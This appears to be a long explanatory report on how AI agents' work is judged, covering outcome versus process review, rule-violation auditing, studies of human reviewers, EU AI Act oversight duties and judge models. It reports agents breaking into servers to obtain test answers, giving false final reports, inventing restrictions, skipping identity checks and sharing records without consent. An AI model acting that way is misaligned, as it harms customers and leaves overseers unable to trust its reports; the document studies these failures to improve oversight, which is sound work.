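A reviewer with a long policy document first has to identify the rules. Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026), in *Willful Disobedience*, automate this step with a tool called AgentPex. A language model reads the agent's tool descriptions and its system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions. The model extracts only rules that are stated explicitly, and returns an empty list if it finds none.

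The rules cover what the agent may tell the user, the order in which it must act, the sequences of tool calls it must never make, and the inputs each tool accepts. For the airline agent, the model extracted 68 rules about messages and 36 about order. The model also uses the task description to predict which steps a good run should take and what the end state should be.

Judge models then compare the transcript with each set of rules and give scores from 0 to 100. The overall score is the weighted average or the lowest score on any critical set, whichever is lower. This keeps good marks on minor matters from hiding a serious failure.

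Sharma and colleagues applied AgentPex to 424 runs from τ²-bench. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a perfect outcome score in 58 of its 140 runs, and AgentPex found at least one violation in 48 of those 58, or 83%.

Many of these violations were trivial. The most common was sending the user a message and making a tool call in the same turn, which the instructions forbid but the customer would probably never notice. It accounted for 449 of the 723 violations that the researchers counted for Claude, across 128 of its 140 runs. If all 128 contained this fault, only 12 runs were free of it, so at least 46 of the 48 flagged successes included it. AgentPex also penalized subjective remarks, such as telling a customer that her itinerary "now makes more sense".

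Other violations carried more risk. Claude did arithmetic 11 times without the calculator tool its instructions required, and a wrong total could mislead a customer even if the database was right. It also failed 30 times to check that a change had gone through. Another model, o4-mini, committed the most serious violations, changing customers' accounts seven times without first confirming their identity. Sharma and colleagues don't break down the 48 flagged successes by type, so we can't tell from the 83% figure how many involved violations that would matter to a customer or an airline.

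The overall scores have the same weakness. Of the three models tested, o4-mini had the highest average at 62.9 and Claude the lowest at 57.6, although only o4-mini had skipped identity checks. An airline choosing an agent by this score would have picked the one with the worst security fault.

### The earlier debate over mathematics

Before agents were in common use, researchers debated whether to judge steps or results, mainly in the context of training language models to reason. Outcome supervision rewards a model for a correct final answer, while process supervision gives it feedback on each step.

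In *The spectrum* (2022), Ought, a research organization that was building AI tools for literature reviews, made a broad case for judging the process. It pointed out that people often trust a result because they understand how it was produced. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood the plan for deploying it, even though nobody had watched a similar telescope unfold. For long-term forecasts or government policy, the outcome may arrive decades too late to learn from.

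Ought also argued that judging the steps is safer. A system rewarded for results will eventually have reason to game the measure of those results, and a system made of small, understandable steps has less opportunity to do so. But Ought admitted that the history of machine learning favored training on outcomes. In image recognition and language processing, systems trained only on the final result had performed much better than more structured ones and replaced them.

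*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato et al., 2022) compared feedback on the steps with feedback on the final answer alone, using school math problems because people could check both the steps and the answer. The two methods produced about the same rate of correct final answers, and feedback on the answer alone needed less labeling. But getting correct reasoning as well required feedback on the steps or a reward model (a model trained to score answers) that imitated such feedback.

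In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues moved to harder, competition-style problems and had people label about 800,000 solution steps. They used reward models to choose the best of many attempted solutions to each problem. The model trained on steps chose a correct solution for 78% of the test problems, compared with 72% for the model trained on final answers. In its announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, OpenAI called the step-trained model "much more reliable" but cautioned that nobody knew whether the result would hold outside mathematics.

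Training has since moved largely toward rewarding outcomes. DeepSeek's 2025 paper on its R1 reasoning model reported rewarding correct final answers and listed step-level reward models among the approaches that hadn't worked well. Lean avoids the conflict because it checks every step, but most agents' tasks have no such checker. A related proposal, to reward an agent's steps according to whether an overseer approves of them in advance, is still discussed. *Thoughts on process-based supervision* notes that since January 2025 people have also called it MONA, short for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval".

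### Scoring progress through subgoals

*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adapted the mathematical work to evaluate agents that operate a computer with a mouse and keyboard. The original OSWorld benchmark checks the files and settings that an agent leaves behind, so an agent that fails at the first stage of a task gets the same zero as one that fails at the ninth.

OSWorld-Pro has 305 tasks, which a language model split into an average of 9.2 subgoals each. People corrected the lists of subgoals and removed tasks in which later subgoals didn't depend on earlier ones. An example task in the annotators' instructions has four subgoals: open a presentation, add a slide at the end, change its title to "Closing remarks" and save the file under a new name.

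Annotators then labeled every step of a set of recorded runs by answering four questions in order. Which subgoal was the agent working toward? Could it complete that subgoal in this environment? Did the step make observable progress? Did it complete the subgoal for the first time? If the subgoal was to add a slide but the presentation program had no button for it, the second answer would be no, which would make the last two no as well. Clicking a working button would count as progress, and would also complete the subgoal if the slide appeared. Checking a finished slide again would count as neither progress nor completion.

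Wang and colleagues scored new agents with a judge model that agreed with people 94.1% of the time on whether an agent had completed a subgoal. The main score is the share of tasks in which an agent completed every feasible subgoal.

| Agent | Tasks with every feasible subgoal completed | Feasible subgoals completed | Steps per completed subgoal | Steps per infeasible subgoal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
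| Claude Opus 4.8 | 77.7% | 86.7% | 6.7 | 12.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76.4% | 89.2% | 9.9 | 39.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 85.6% | 7.2 | 9.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.8% | 93.1% | 4.9 | 17.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.4% | 93.2% | 5.6 | 26.8 |
| MiniMax M3 | 28.9% | 52.5% | 21.2 | 80.7 |

The first five agents are within about three points of each other on the main score, and each attempted the tasks only once, so their order means little. The other columns separate them better. GPT-5.6 Sol finished slightly fewer tasks than Claude Opus 4.8 but more of the subgoals, which suggests that it got further before failing. Claude Sonnet 5 took four times as many steps as Claude Opus 5 on impossible subgoals. In one run, Opus 5 completed everything but took 59 irrelevant steps.

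A developer can use such results to find where an agent wastes effort, but they are less useful for finding corrupt successes. Wang and colleagues argue for examining the process partly because agents have broken into outside servers to get a test's answers. Yet their four labels record progress but not whether the agent's actions were permitted, so they might not flag an agent that completed every subgoal and also deleted a file nobody had asked it to touch.

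### Valid routes that nobody expected

Any list of correct steps risks penalizing a good agent for doing the task differently. An agent editing the presentation might save it under the new name before adding the slide, to protect the original. In OSWorld-Pro, a step can only target the current subgoal or the next one, so the early save would match neither and look like wasted effort.

Anthropic objects to required sequences of tool calls because of this problem. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* gives developers of coding agents similar advice, recommending a looser check, such as a judge model that decides whether the agent's steps solved the problem "successfully and safely". Such a check still has to examine the steps, because an agent can reach a safe-looking result by dangerous means.

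Supporters of process review can reply that a reviewer should count only violations of rules fixed before the run, so the agent may take any route that follows them. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) shows that this is possible, using 47 simulated cases, based on real ones, in which an agent deals with insurers, clinics and suppliers to help a patient get care. A program checks each action as the agent takes it. The agent must have any permission it needs, such as the patient's consent to share records, base its claims on sources it has confirmed, and avoid prohibited actions.

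Beyond that, the agent can proceed as it likes, and some required outcomes can take several forms. Before accepting a case, the researchers confirmed that an agent could reach every required outcome without breaking a rule. Across 14 models, 921 of 1,974 runs reached all the required outcomes, but 254 of those (28%) broke at least one rule. In 164 runs, the agent lacked a permission it needed. Claude Opus 5 reached the outcomes in 81.6% of its runs, but it both reached them and followed the rules in only 52.5% of its runs.

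These figures are better evidence for process review than the 83% from AgentPex, because the rules concern things like consent and no judge model decides the grade. Grading this way covers less, though, because Vasudevan and colleagues left out 134 rules of conduct that would have required someone to interpret the transcript.

The reply works less neatly on the other examples:

| What the reviewer found | Was there a rule before the run? | Why it matters |
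|---|---|---|
| An agent shared a patient's records without consent | Yes | Nobody can undo the disclosure |
| An agent charged $209 after the customer agreed to $69 | Yes | The customer lost money he hadn't agreed to spend |
| An agent sent a message and called a tool in the same turn | Yes | The customer was unaffected |
| An agent didn't check that its cancellations had gone through | No, a model predicted this step | The airline's system might have failed silently |
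| A coding agent tried fixes at random until one passed | No | The run cost more and may not succeed next time |

If the rules were fixed in advance, an agent wouldn't be judged against the predicted steps that AgentPex adds to the written ones. Most lucky passes would also fall outside the review, because they show poor skill but usually break no rule. A developer can still measure poor skill by repeating the task. Repetition won't expose an agent that skips the identity check every time, so rule-breaking needs a separate review.

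However, the reply doesn't address trivial rules. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) describes a run in which an agent confirmed a customer's identity, got her approval and made all three of the changes she wanted. A judge model rejected the run only because the agent had written to her and called tools in the same turns. It rejected another run because the agent hadn't reminded the customer to check that she had listed every item she wanted to exchange. That reminder matters more than it may seem to, because τ-bench's shop allows only one exchange per order, and a customer who forgot an item couldn't add it later.

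Someone who knows what a rule is for therefore also has to decide in advance how important it is. Sharma and colleagues suggest that developers state which instructions are mandatory and which are advice. In *PolicyGuide* (2026), for example, two of the authors independently turned τ²-bench's telephone policy and support manual into a list of required steps, then reconciled their versions. The list requires an agent to diagnose a fault before trying to fix it, which the benchmark does not. A standard agent design passed both the benchmark's test and the list's in only 17.5% of runs, and the authors' own system did so in 56.2%. If the manual's order is merely advice, some of the runs counted as failures used a valid alternative.

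Even a written rule can be hard to apply consistently. In two runs of the same airline task, GPT-5 and Mistral-Large-3 each told a customer that she couldn't add insurance after booking. Cao and colleagues describe GPT-5's statement as a correct refusal and Mistral-Large-3's as a "fabricated restriction". Both agents had the same policy, so at least one verdict must be wrong. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) avoids such inconsistency by translating policies into formal rules that a program checks. But the program can only check what appears in the structure of the tool calls, so it would miss a false statement about insurance.

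Process review can be more tolerant than an outcome check. In the same task, GPT-5 refused to cancel or change the customer's ticket, as the policy required, then found her a new flight that she was allowed to book. The conversation ended before GPT-5 could book it, and the run passed because the database hadn't changed. Cao and colleagues point out that if GPT-5 had booked the flight, the benchmark would have failed the run. A reviewer who compared the booking with the policy would have found nothing wrong.

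## The case for review by people

Outcome checks and written rules both require somebody to decide before the run what a good result and a permitted step would be, and people often can't. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) gave 12 employees of a large technology company an agent that browses the web, and several changed the task once they saw how it was going. Some added dishes to a food order after they saw the menu. One had asked for every tuna appetizer on a recipe site, noticed that the agent had found only five of the six, and decided that five was probably enough, although a test written in advance would have failed that run.

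Another task was to work out how much a family would save at the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes instead of daily tickets for four visits. The aquarium's prices varied from day to day. Three participants noticed this and wanted different calculations, based on the average price, the highest price or only weekend prices. The agent also had to assume whether the family lived in Washington State, and it seems to have chosen whichever answer took the least effort. It assumed they didn't live there when using the aquarium's site, where residents had to tick a box, but assumed they did when using a children's museum's site that showed every price on one page. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that the benchmark answers they used also favored the easiest path, so an agent could match the benchmark answer and still be wrong for the family.

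People also know things that no test checks for. A researcher told Suh and colleagues that a single incorrect if-statement, a line of code that chooses between two courses of action, had invalidated a whole experiment. The researcher caught it only because someone who knew the field thought the result looked suspicious. Experienced programmers also consider security and ease of maintenance without writing them down as requirements, and maintainers reject some patches that pass every test.

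The third argument is that people are responsible for the result. If the shop's agent refunds an impostor, the shop loses the money and has to explain the mistake to the real customer. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) quotes a developer who reads and approves every line an agent writes, because colleagues make decisions that depend on the developer knowing exactly how the code works. Another developer in the study could imagine never looking at an agent's code again, but only if people reviewed the tests and took full responsibility for them.

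These are good reasons for people to have the last word on what counts as good work, but the evidence on how well people find mistakes in it is much less favorable.

### How developers oversee agents

Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about what they did before, during and after an agent's run. They identified four forms of oversight:

- In a priori control, developers set limits before giving the agent a task, for example with a list of things it must never delete or a file of standing instructions about the project.
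- In co-planning, they agree on an approach with the agent, split the work into small pieces and sometimes write the crucial lines of code themselves.
- In real-time monitoring, they watch the agent work and step in if it goes wrong.
- In post hoc review, they examine and correct the work afterwards. The developers talked about this most.

Developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. Dhanorkar and colleagues think co-planning explains this, because an agent with a small, simple task finishes quickly and the developer can wait for the result. One developer found that an agent corrected mid-run failed to get back on track, so it was better to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. Developers relied on indirect signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run, instead of reading the agent's reasoning.

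How closely the developers reviewed the finished work depended on what it was for. One who only needed a prototype for a demonstration was happy to let the agent "run wild". Another reviewed an agent's changes to existing software more strictly than a colleague's. Such reviews were slow because the developers hadn't written the code. One who only wanted to change a font size spent quite a while working out how the code worked. After asking the agent to fix a problem, the developers also had to review everything again, since it might have changed other parts of the code.

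Dhanorkar and colleagues acknowledge that the small tasks made review easier, so reviewing a run that lasts several hours is probably harder than their interviewees described.

### Four shortcuts and how they fail

Because they couldn't read everything, the developers used four shortcuts.

Many reviewers judged the agent's work by its plan, which they had often helped to write and which was much quicker to read than code. This method fails if the agent departs from the plan, or if it follows the plan but gets a detail wrong. One engineer interviewed by Suh and colleagues confirmed that an agent had followed the intended plan, and only later discovered an error in the code that affected the result.

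Developers also treated passing tests as a guarantee that code was correct, and used failed tests to decide where to look. Several pointed out that this kind of outcome check is only as good as the tests. Some had agents write the tests too, but an agent that misunderstands the task can then build the same mistake into both the code and the tests.

The third shortcut was skimming. One developer looked over the names and inputs of new functions, then compared the agent's actions with its explanations to check that it "did the right thing based on what it said". This comparison can show that the agent's account is consistent, but final reports are sometimes false, and an agent can give a consistent account of a bad decision. Skimming is also poor at catching errors that look normal, such as the wrong sample size that one of Suh and colleagues' interviewees found.

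Developers tended to trust agents on subjects they didn't know themselves. One accepted an agent's use of an unfamiliar software library because the developer had no way to judge it. Another released a feature in Go, a programming language the developer hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that they "looked legit". A reviewer in this position lacks the knowledge that makes human review valuable. One developer gave two agents the same instructions and had more confidence when their answers were similar, but two agents can make the same mistake.

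Dhanorkar and colleagues at first disagreed about whether these habits were risky shortcuts or ways of coping. They concluded that the habits were imperfect but necessary, because agents produce more than their users can examine. Nobody checked the developers' verdicts, so we can't tell from the interviews how many mistakes each shortcut lets through. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and all 17 used agents regularly. Less experienced people may well find review harder.

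### Coming back to a long run

Suh and colleagues interviewed 12 researchers and engineers, who gave agents longer tasks but didn't spend proportionally longer reviewing the results. A neuroscientist whose runs took from 5 to more than 19 hours spent over two hours making sense of the results. Another researcher's runs took only 5 to 30 minutes, but the review took 30 minutes to an hour.

Suh and colleagues group the interviewees' problems into three kinds. The first, which they call decision transparency, is the difficulty of finding out what the agent decided and why. All 12 interviewees described this problem. One had seen an agent discard promising hypotheses without giving a visible reason. Another complained that agents make choices that are a matter of taste without telling the researcher.

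The second difficulty, artifact sensemaking, is combining everything the agent produced. All 12 had trouble with this too and reported that they often or always felt overwhelmed by the volume. Reading the reports one at a time didn't reveal which findings contradicted each other. One neuroscientist built a table by hand, with brain areas as rows and stages of the experiment as columns, to see where each hypothesis had held up.

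The third, goal provenance, is connecting the work to the question the researcher wanted to answer. A plan set out the overall task but didn't specify which hypotheses to pursue first or how to resolve an ambiguity. Researchers had to work out afterwards whether the agent's choices had served their purpose. One researcher had the agent consult a file of research goals and preferences during every review.

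These difficulties affected how much work people delegated. Every interviewee said they delegated more when they could see that the agent's decisions were relevant to their question.

### How many errors people find

The three studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues come closer to measuring how well people review. Each had 12 participants and used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that operates a web browser and shows its plan, actions and screenshots.

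In the first, participants ran three tasks at the same time and could correct the agent as it worked. Together, the person and the agent got the pizza order wrong in one of nine completed attempts, the list of tuna recipes in five of ten, and the aquarium calculation in ten of twelve. The scoring was lenient, because the researchers accepted any default assumption that a participant hadn't ruled out.

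Many of the errors were small but changed the answer. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of those three reached the correct answer. In the failed pizza order, the log recorded three added items but the cart contained only two, and the participant believed the log. Another participant noticed that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website but trusted it anyway. Running three tasks at once in an unfamiliar program may have made people less careful than usual.

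The second study was closer to ordinary review after the fact. Participants saw a question and the answer from a finished run, and had to decide whether the answer was correct. They could also reply that there was too little information to tell, which the researchers counted as right for some tasks. The full transcript was always available, along with one of three summaries:

- The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows.
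- The citation summary explained the answer in a short text, with phrases that opened the relevant screenshots.
- The specification listed the requirements that a correct answer had to meet and the assumptions that the agent had made, such as that a family buying a museum membership wouldn't bring guests.

| Summary | Correct verdicts on wrong answers | Correct verdicts on right answers | Average time per answer |
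|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 390 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

Each design had its own three tasks, two with wrong answers and one with a right answer, so some of the difference may come from the tasks. The participants' explanations are probably more informative. Participants who approved a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart can show that an agent looked up ticket prices without showing that it guessed one of them.

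This complicates the case for judging the steps. Someone who reads an outline of sensible steps may conclude that the result is right, but drawing that conclusion is different from checking each step against a rule. Yet participants also struggled without the outline. Several found the specification confusing because it separated facts from the order in which the agent had found them, and they turned to the full transcript more often when using it than when using the other summaries. On average, they ranked the full transcript first for checking answers and last for overall preference.

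### A faster review with the same errors

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new interface that combined the specification with the transcript. It showed whether the agent had met each requirement, contradicted it or left it unknown, and linked to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with a version of the original display and four with the new interface. Half the answers in each set were wrong, and participants had about five minutes per answer.

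The researchers report the differences as Hedges' g, which is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results, with a correction for small samples. They treat 0.2 as a small effect, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

| Measure | Original display | New interface | Hedges' g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts, all answers | 73% | 77% | 0.18 |
| Time, all answers | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 |
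| Time when participants correctly rejected a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 |
| Confidence when they approved a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 | −0.23 |
| Confidence when they approved a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 |

The time saving of 0.65 applies only to errors that participants found. Across all answers, they saved about 12 seconds. Even the larger effect has a 95% confidence interval that includes zero, so it could be due to chance.

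Participants gave 37 correct verdicts out of 48 with the new interface, compared with 35 with the original display. The paper's averages imply that they rejected two right answers with the original display and none with the new interface. With each, they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers and approved the other 11, so the new interface didn't help them catch more errors. The study had only 12 participants, and a larger one could still find a real benefit or a real harm.

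The change in confidence may be the most worrying result. With the original display, people were less confident when they approved a wrong answer than when they approved a right one, so a manager could have sent the low-confidence approvals to a second reviewer. With the new interface, they were about equally confident in both cases, so their confidence no longer helped identify wrong approvals.

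One possible cause is that the checklist relied on the agent's account. The researchers wrote the checklist by hand, but it showed a green check mark even when the agent had wrongly recorded that it met a requirement. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that these marks may have raised participants' confidence. Participants also tended to check the parts that were easy to verify, such as arithmetic, and miss errors elsewhere. But they could use the web, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden some of the difference between the two displays.

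### Measured accuracy and reported ease

Suh and colleagues got much more favorable results with Atlas, their program for reviewing long research runs. Atlas shows the agent's decisions as a tree, including directions the agent rejected or postponed, and lets the user arrange the run's papers, hypotheses and findings as a table, timeline or graph. Fourteen researchers each reviewed two runs on questions of their own, one in Atlas and one in a standard workspace with a chat panel and a document viewer. The runs took 84 minutes on average and left about 170 items to review.

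Participants found the agent's work easier to review when it was better organized. They gave Atlas a median rating of 6.0 out of 7 for making the agent's decisions clear, compared with 3.8 for the standard workspace. Their median workload score was also lower with Atlas, at 8.8 compared with 12.0 on a scale of 0 to 20. Both versions contained the rejected directions, but in the standard workspace people often couldn't find them in the agent's long narration.

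The study didn't measure whether participants' conclusions were right, and Suh and colleagues say it doesn't establish better verification. Misplaced confidence rose in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study, which is a good reason not to treat such ratings as a substitute for measuring accuracy. Some participants also found the two versions equally useful for harder questions, such as whether findings contradicted one another.

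Atlas corrected at least one misunderstanding. Six participants kept using it for about a week, and one of them had concluded from the chat summary that an experiment had run successfully. The decision tree showed that the agent had failed to retrieve the intended dataset.

Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) measured accuracy in *From Watching to Steering*. Their program, VibeTrace, draws a coding agent's transcript as a branching diagram. They showed 20 people excerpts from ten real coding sessions, each with a multiple-choice question about what had happened, where an error was or what had caused it. Participants answered five questions with VibeTrace and five with the ordinary text log. They got 95% right with VibeTrace, averaging 44.0 seconds per question, and 76% right with the log, averaging 99.7 seconds.

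This is good evidence that a diagram helps people find and understand something they are looking for. But people who are asked what caused an error already know there is one. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants had to decide whether anything was wrong, which is usually the reviewer's job. The two displays also used different material. Yan and colleagues built theirs from recorded actions because developers they had interviewed distrusted agents' summaries, whereas the Microsoft checklist repeated the agent's claims. In a fair test of VibeTrace as a review tool, people would see a mix of good and bad runs and decide which to accept.

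### Judging a run when the result is known

Reviewers of finished work usually know how it turned out. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) found that this knowledge affects how people rate a decision even when it shouldn't. In five studies, they gave students descriptions of medical decisions and gambles along with their results.

In one case given to students, a physician went ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and lengthen his life, but that killed 8% of patients. The operation succeeded in one version, and the man died in the other. The risk was the same in both, and the students knew everything relevant that the physician had known. They still tended to rate a decision as better, and the person who made it as more competent, when the result was good. They were also more willing to let that person decide for them. Students who were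 asked said that results shouldn't affect such judgments.

The same bias could affect a review of the shop's refunds. Suppose an agent skips the identity check in two identical conversations, and one of the customers later turns out to be an impostor. The agent's steps deserve the same verdict in both runs, but a reviewer who knows the results may condemn the run with the impostor and excuse the other. Because impostors are rare, this bias will mostly make reviewers too lenient. It can also make them too harsh, such as when an agent did everything correctly but the payment system then rejected the refund.

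An outcome can be useful evidence when the record is incomplete, because a bad one may point to a mistake missing from the log. Baron and Hershey ruled this out by telling the students everything relevant. A complete transcript gives a reviewer nearly all the relevant facts, but many logs are far from complete.

One remedy is to hide the result until the reviewer has judged the steps. For the refund, someone would cut the transcript just before the payment system's reply and remove the final report and the verdict of any outcome check. The reviewer would read the customer's request, the shop's rule and the agent's actions, then record whether each action was acceptable given what the agent knew at the time. The reviewer would then see the payment records and judge the end state without changing the first verdict, so the shop would have separate judgments of the agent's conduct and of the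 refund.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues observed people inferring that an answer was right because the process seemed reasonable. Judging the process and the end state separately guards against this mistake, because the reviewer has to look at the end state before accepting it, however sensible the steps seemed.

Long runs are harder to review this way because results arrive throughout, and a coding agent may run tests dozens of times before it stops. A reviewer could read the transcript in stages and judge each important decision before seeing what followed, but this would take longer and is probably practical only for a sample of runs or serious incidents. Reviewers need to see the result eventually. The researcher with the faulty if-statement found the error only because the result looked wrong. Baron and Hershey's students were judging people, and the bias may be stronger or weaker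 when people judge agents.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. The high-risk uses listed on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include scoring exams, sorting job applications and deciding who can get credit. An agent that screened the shop's job applicants would be classified as high-risk, but one that only handled refunds normally would not.

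Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires these systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, these people must be able to interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse it, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on what a system produces.

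Being aware of automation bias may not be enough to prevent it. One participant in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study admitted they could switch off mentally when using such systems. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier say the Act divides responsibility for this bias unevenly between providers, who develop the systems, and deployers, who use them.

Under Article 26, deployers must ensure competent human oversight, monitor the system's operation and keep its logs for at least six months, according to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 26*. The wording that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in its own *Article 26* requires deployers to keep only the logs under their control.

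None of these duties applies yet, because the EU amended the Act in July 2026 to postpone them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published in the Official Journal of the European Union, cites delays in preparing technical standards among the reasons. The new schedule covers the whole block of high-risk rules that contains the three articles, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The rules will apply from December 2, 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act*, updated in October 2026.

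Even then, the three articles won't generally require a person to review every run. The main exception is for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately verify an identification before a deployer acts on it, unless the system is for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum and the requirement is disproportionate under the law.

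## The case for having AI models read every run

Agents already produce far more text than people can read. Pilditch and colleagues examined an agent that had to write a machine-learning paper. It and its helpers generated over nine million words, which would take a person reading 250 words a minute about 600 hours to read once. Supporters of automated review want a judge model to read every run and people to examine the ones it flags.

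Having an AI model read a run costs much less than paying a person to do it. People needed 5 to 20 hours per task to label every step of the agents' work in OSWorld-Pro, the benchmark of computer tasks. Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol label the steps of all 305 tasks, which cost about $250, or 82 cents a task. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna cost 5 cents a task but was less accurate. A person would usually need less time for an ordinary review, which doesn't require a label on every step, but few companies could pay people to read thousands of long runs a day.

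Reading every run also catches failures too rare to appear in a small sample. Unlike a fixed outcome check, a judge model can accept a good result that nobody described in advance. These advantages matter only if the judge is usually right, and its accuracy depends heavily on the question it is asked.

### What a judge model sees and returns

To judge the shop's refunds, a developer would give a language model the customer's request, the shop's rule, the transcript and, ideally, the payment records. The developer would also write a rubric, a list of questions with the standard for answering each one. Did the agent refund $40 on the right order? Did it confirm the customer's identity first? Is its final report true? The model would explain its reasoning and then answer in a fixed format so that a program can count the answers.

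*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) presents a judge of this kind for agents that use websites. The judge receives the user's goal and, for each step, the web address, the agent's action and the agent's stated reasoning. It also receives the final page, either as a screenshot or as an accessibility tree (the text outline that browsers provide for screen readers). It then assesses whether the agent succeeded, whether it took unnecessary actions that could have side effects, how efficient it was, and whether it got stuck in a loop.

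The evidence a judge sees affects its verdicts. Lù and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini, acting as the judge, recognized 74% of successful runs without the final page and 86% with the page's accessibility tree. Adding a screenshot to the tree reduced this to 82%, perhaps because the extra material was distracting. An older design gave the judge another model's summary of how the pages had changed. Of the runs this judge passed, 52.5% were successful, compared with 67.7% for a judge that used the same model, Llama 3.3, but saw the final page directly.

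Before relying on a judge, a developer has to compare its answers with labels from experts. Many judges return a probability of success, so the developer must also choose a cut-off. Suppose experts have labeled 200 runs of a shop's refund agent. With a cut-off of 50%, the judge passes 150 runs, of which 15 are bad. With a cut-off of 90%, it passes 100, of which 2 are bad, but 37 more good runs go to a person for review. The developer picks the cut-off the shop prefers, then measures the judge again on labeled runs that weren't used to choose it.

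A confidence cut-off that suits one kind of work may fail on another. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, had cheap models judge chatbot replies and send the cases they were unsure about to Claude Opus 5.5. On a test of whether replies followed instructions, sending 17% of the cases to Opus was enough to match the 91.7% accuracy of using Opus for everything. On another benchmark, one of the cheap models, using a cut-off chosen in advance, sent no cases to Opus. Subramanian concludes that developers need a few hundred labeled examples from the work they want to judge.

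### Agreement with experts about web tasks

Lù and colleagues' main contribution was a large set of expert labels. They collected 1,302 runs by four agents on five benchmarks of web tasks, and one of six web-agent researchers labeled each run. When a second expert labeled one group of runs, the two agreed about success 89.3% of the time. Lù and colleagues then tested 12 judges and the benchmarks' own rule-based checks.

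No judge tested had a precision above 70%, where precision is the share of the runs a judge passed that had actually succeeded. The best judge, which used GPT-4o, had a precision of 69.8%, so about three in ten of the runs it passed were failures. Its recall was 83.1%, meaning it passed that share of the successful runs.

The rule-based checks made the opposite mistake, rejecting 44% of the runs that the experts considered successful. Their precision was 83.8%, but their recall was only 55.9%. In one task, the user asked for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent that named Acadia National Park in a full sentence failed because the check accepted only the park's name. The checks did better on the basic office tasks in WorkArena, where they accepted 92% of successful runs and no failed ones.

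These errors affect how good each agent looks:

| Agent | Success rate according to experts | According to the GPT-4o judge | According to the rule-based checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 33.0% | 38.0% | 20.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.3% | 35.3% | 16.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 22.3% | 31.7% | 19.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 17.0% | 17.5% | 13.3% |

The judge overrated every agent but ranked them in the same order as the experts did. The rule-based checks differed from the experts by ranking Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o. The judge was therefore more useful for comparing agents, but using it to collect successful runs for training a new agent would have let in too many failures.

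Many of the judges' mistakes came from overlooking a detail. One user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent put the right cereal in the cart and stopped, but the judge wrote that the agent had bought it. Judges also tended to accept an agent's incorrect reasoning.

The judges did worst on side effects. The GPT-4o judge caught 91.7% of the runs in which experts saw a risk of side effects, but its precision was 7.7%, so about 12 of every 13 flags were false alarms. The wording of the question may be part of the problem. It covers unnecessary actions that *could* have unintended effects, so a cautious reader could say yes to almost any run with a wasted click.

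### Newer judges on the same runs

In 2026, Subramanian re-tested 292 of the runs with four judges based on newer models: Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, and GPT-5.6 with and without reasoning. Their precision was 77% to 89%, well above the older judges' limit of 70%, but their recall was only 35% to 65%. About 92 of the runs were successful, so each judge rejected roughly 30 to 60 of them.

The new judges therefore make roughly the same trade-off as the rule-based checks that Lù and colleagues criticized for rejecting valid work. Some of this strictness may come from the test, which left out screenshots, cut the agent's reasoning at each step to the first 400 characters, and shortened the final page. The judges may reasonably have rejected some runs because they couldn't see proof of success.

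The low recall is also partly due to the cut-off. Subramanian counted a run as passed if the judge gave it at least a 50% chance of success. AUROC, which doesn't depend on a cut-off, ranged from about 0.87 for Haiku to 0.93 for Opus, so the judges usually ranked a successful run above a failed one. A lower cut-off would have passed more of the good runs, with some loss of precision. The low recall is a reason to calibrate these judges, but it doesn't show that they can't tell good runs from bad.

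The four judges still detected side effects poorly, with F1 scores of 27% to 34%, though these figures are imprecise because only 19 of the runs contained side effects. The same judges detected loops well, with F1 scores of 84% to 90%. Loops are visible in the list of actions, but recognizing a side effect depends on what the user wanted left alone.

### Agreement with people about each step

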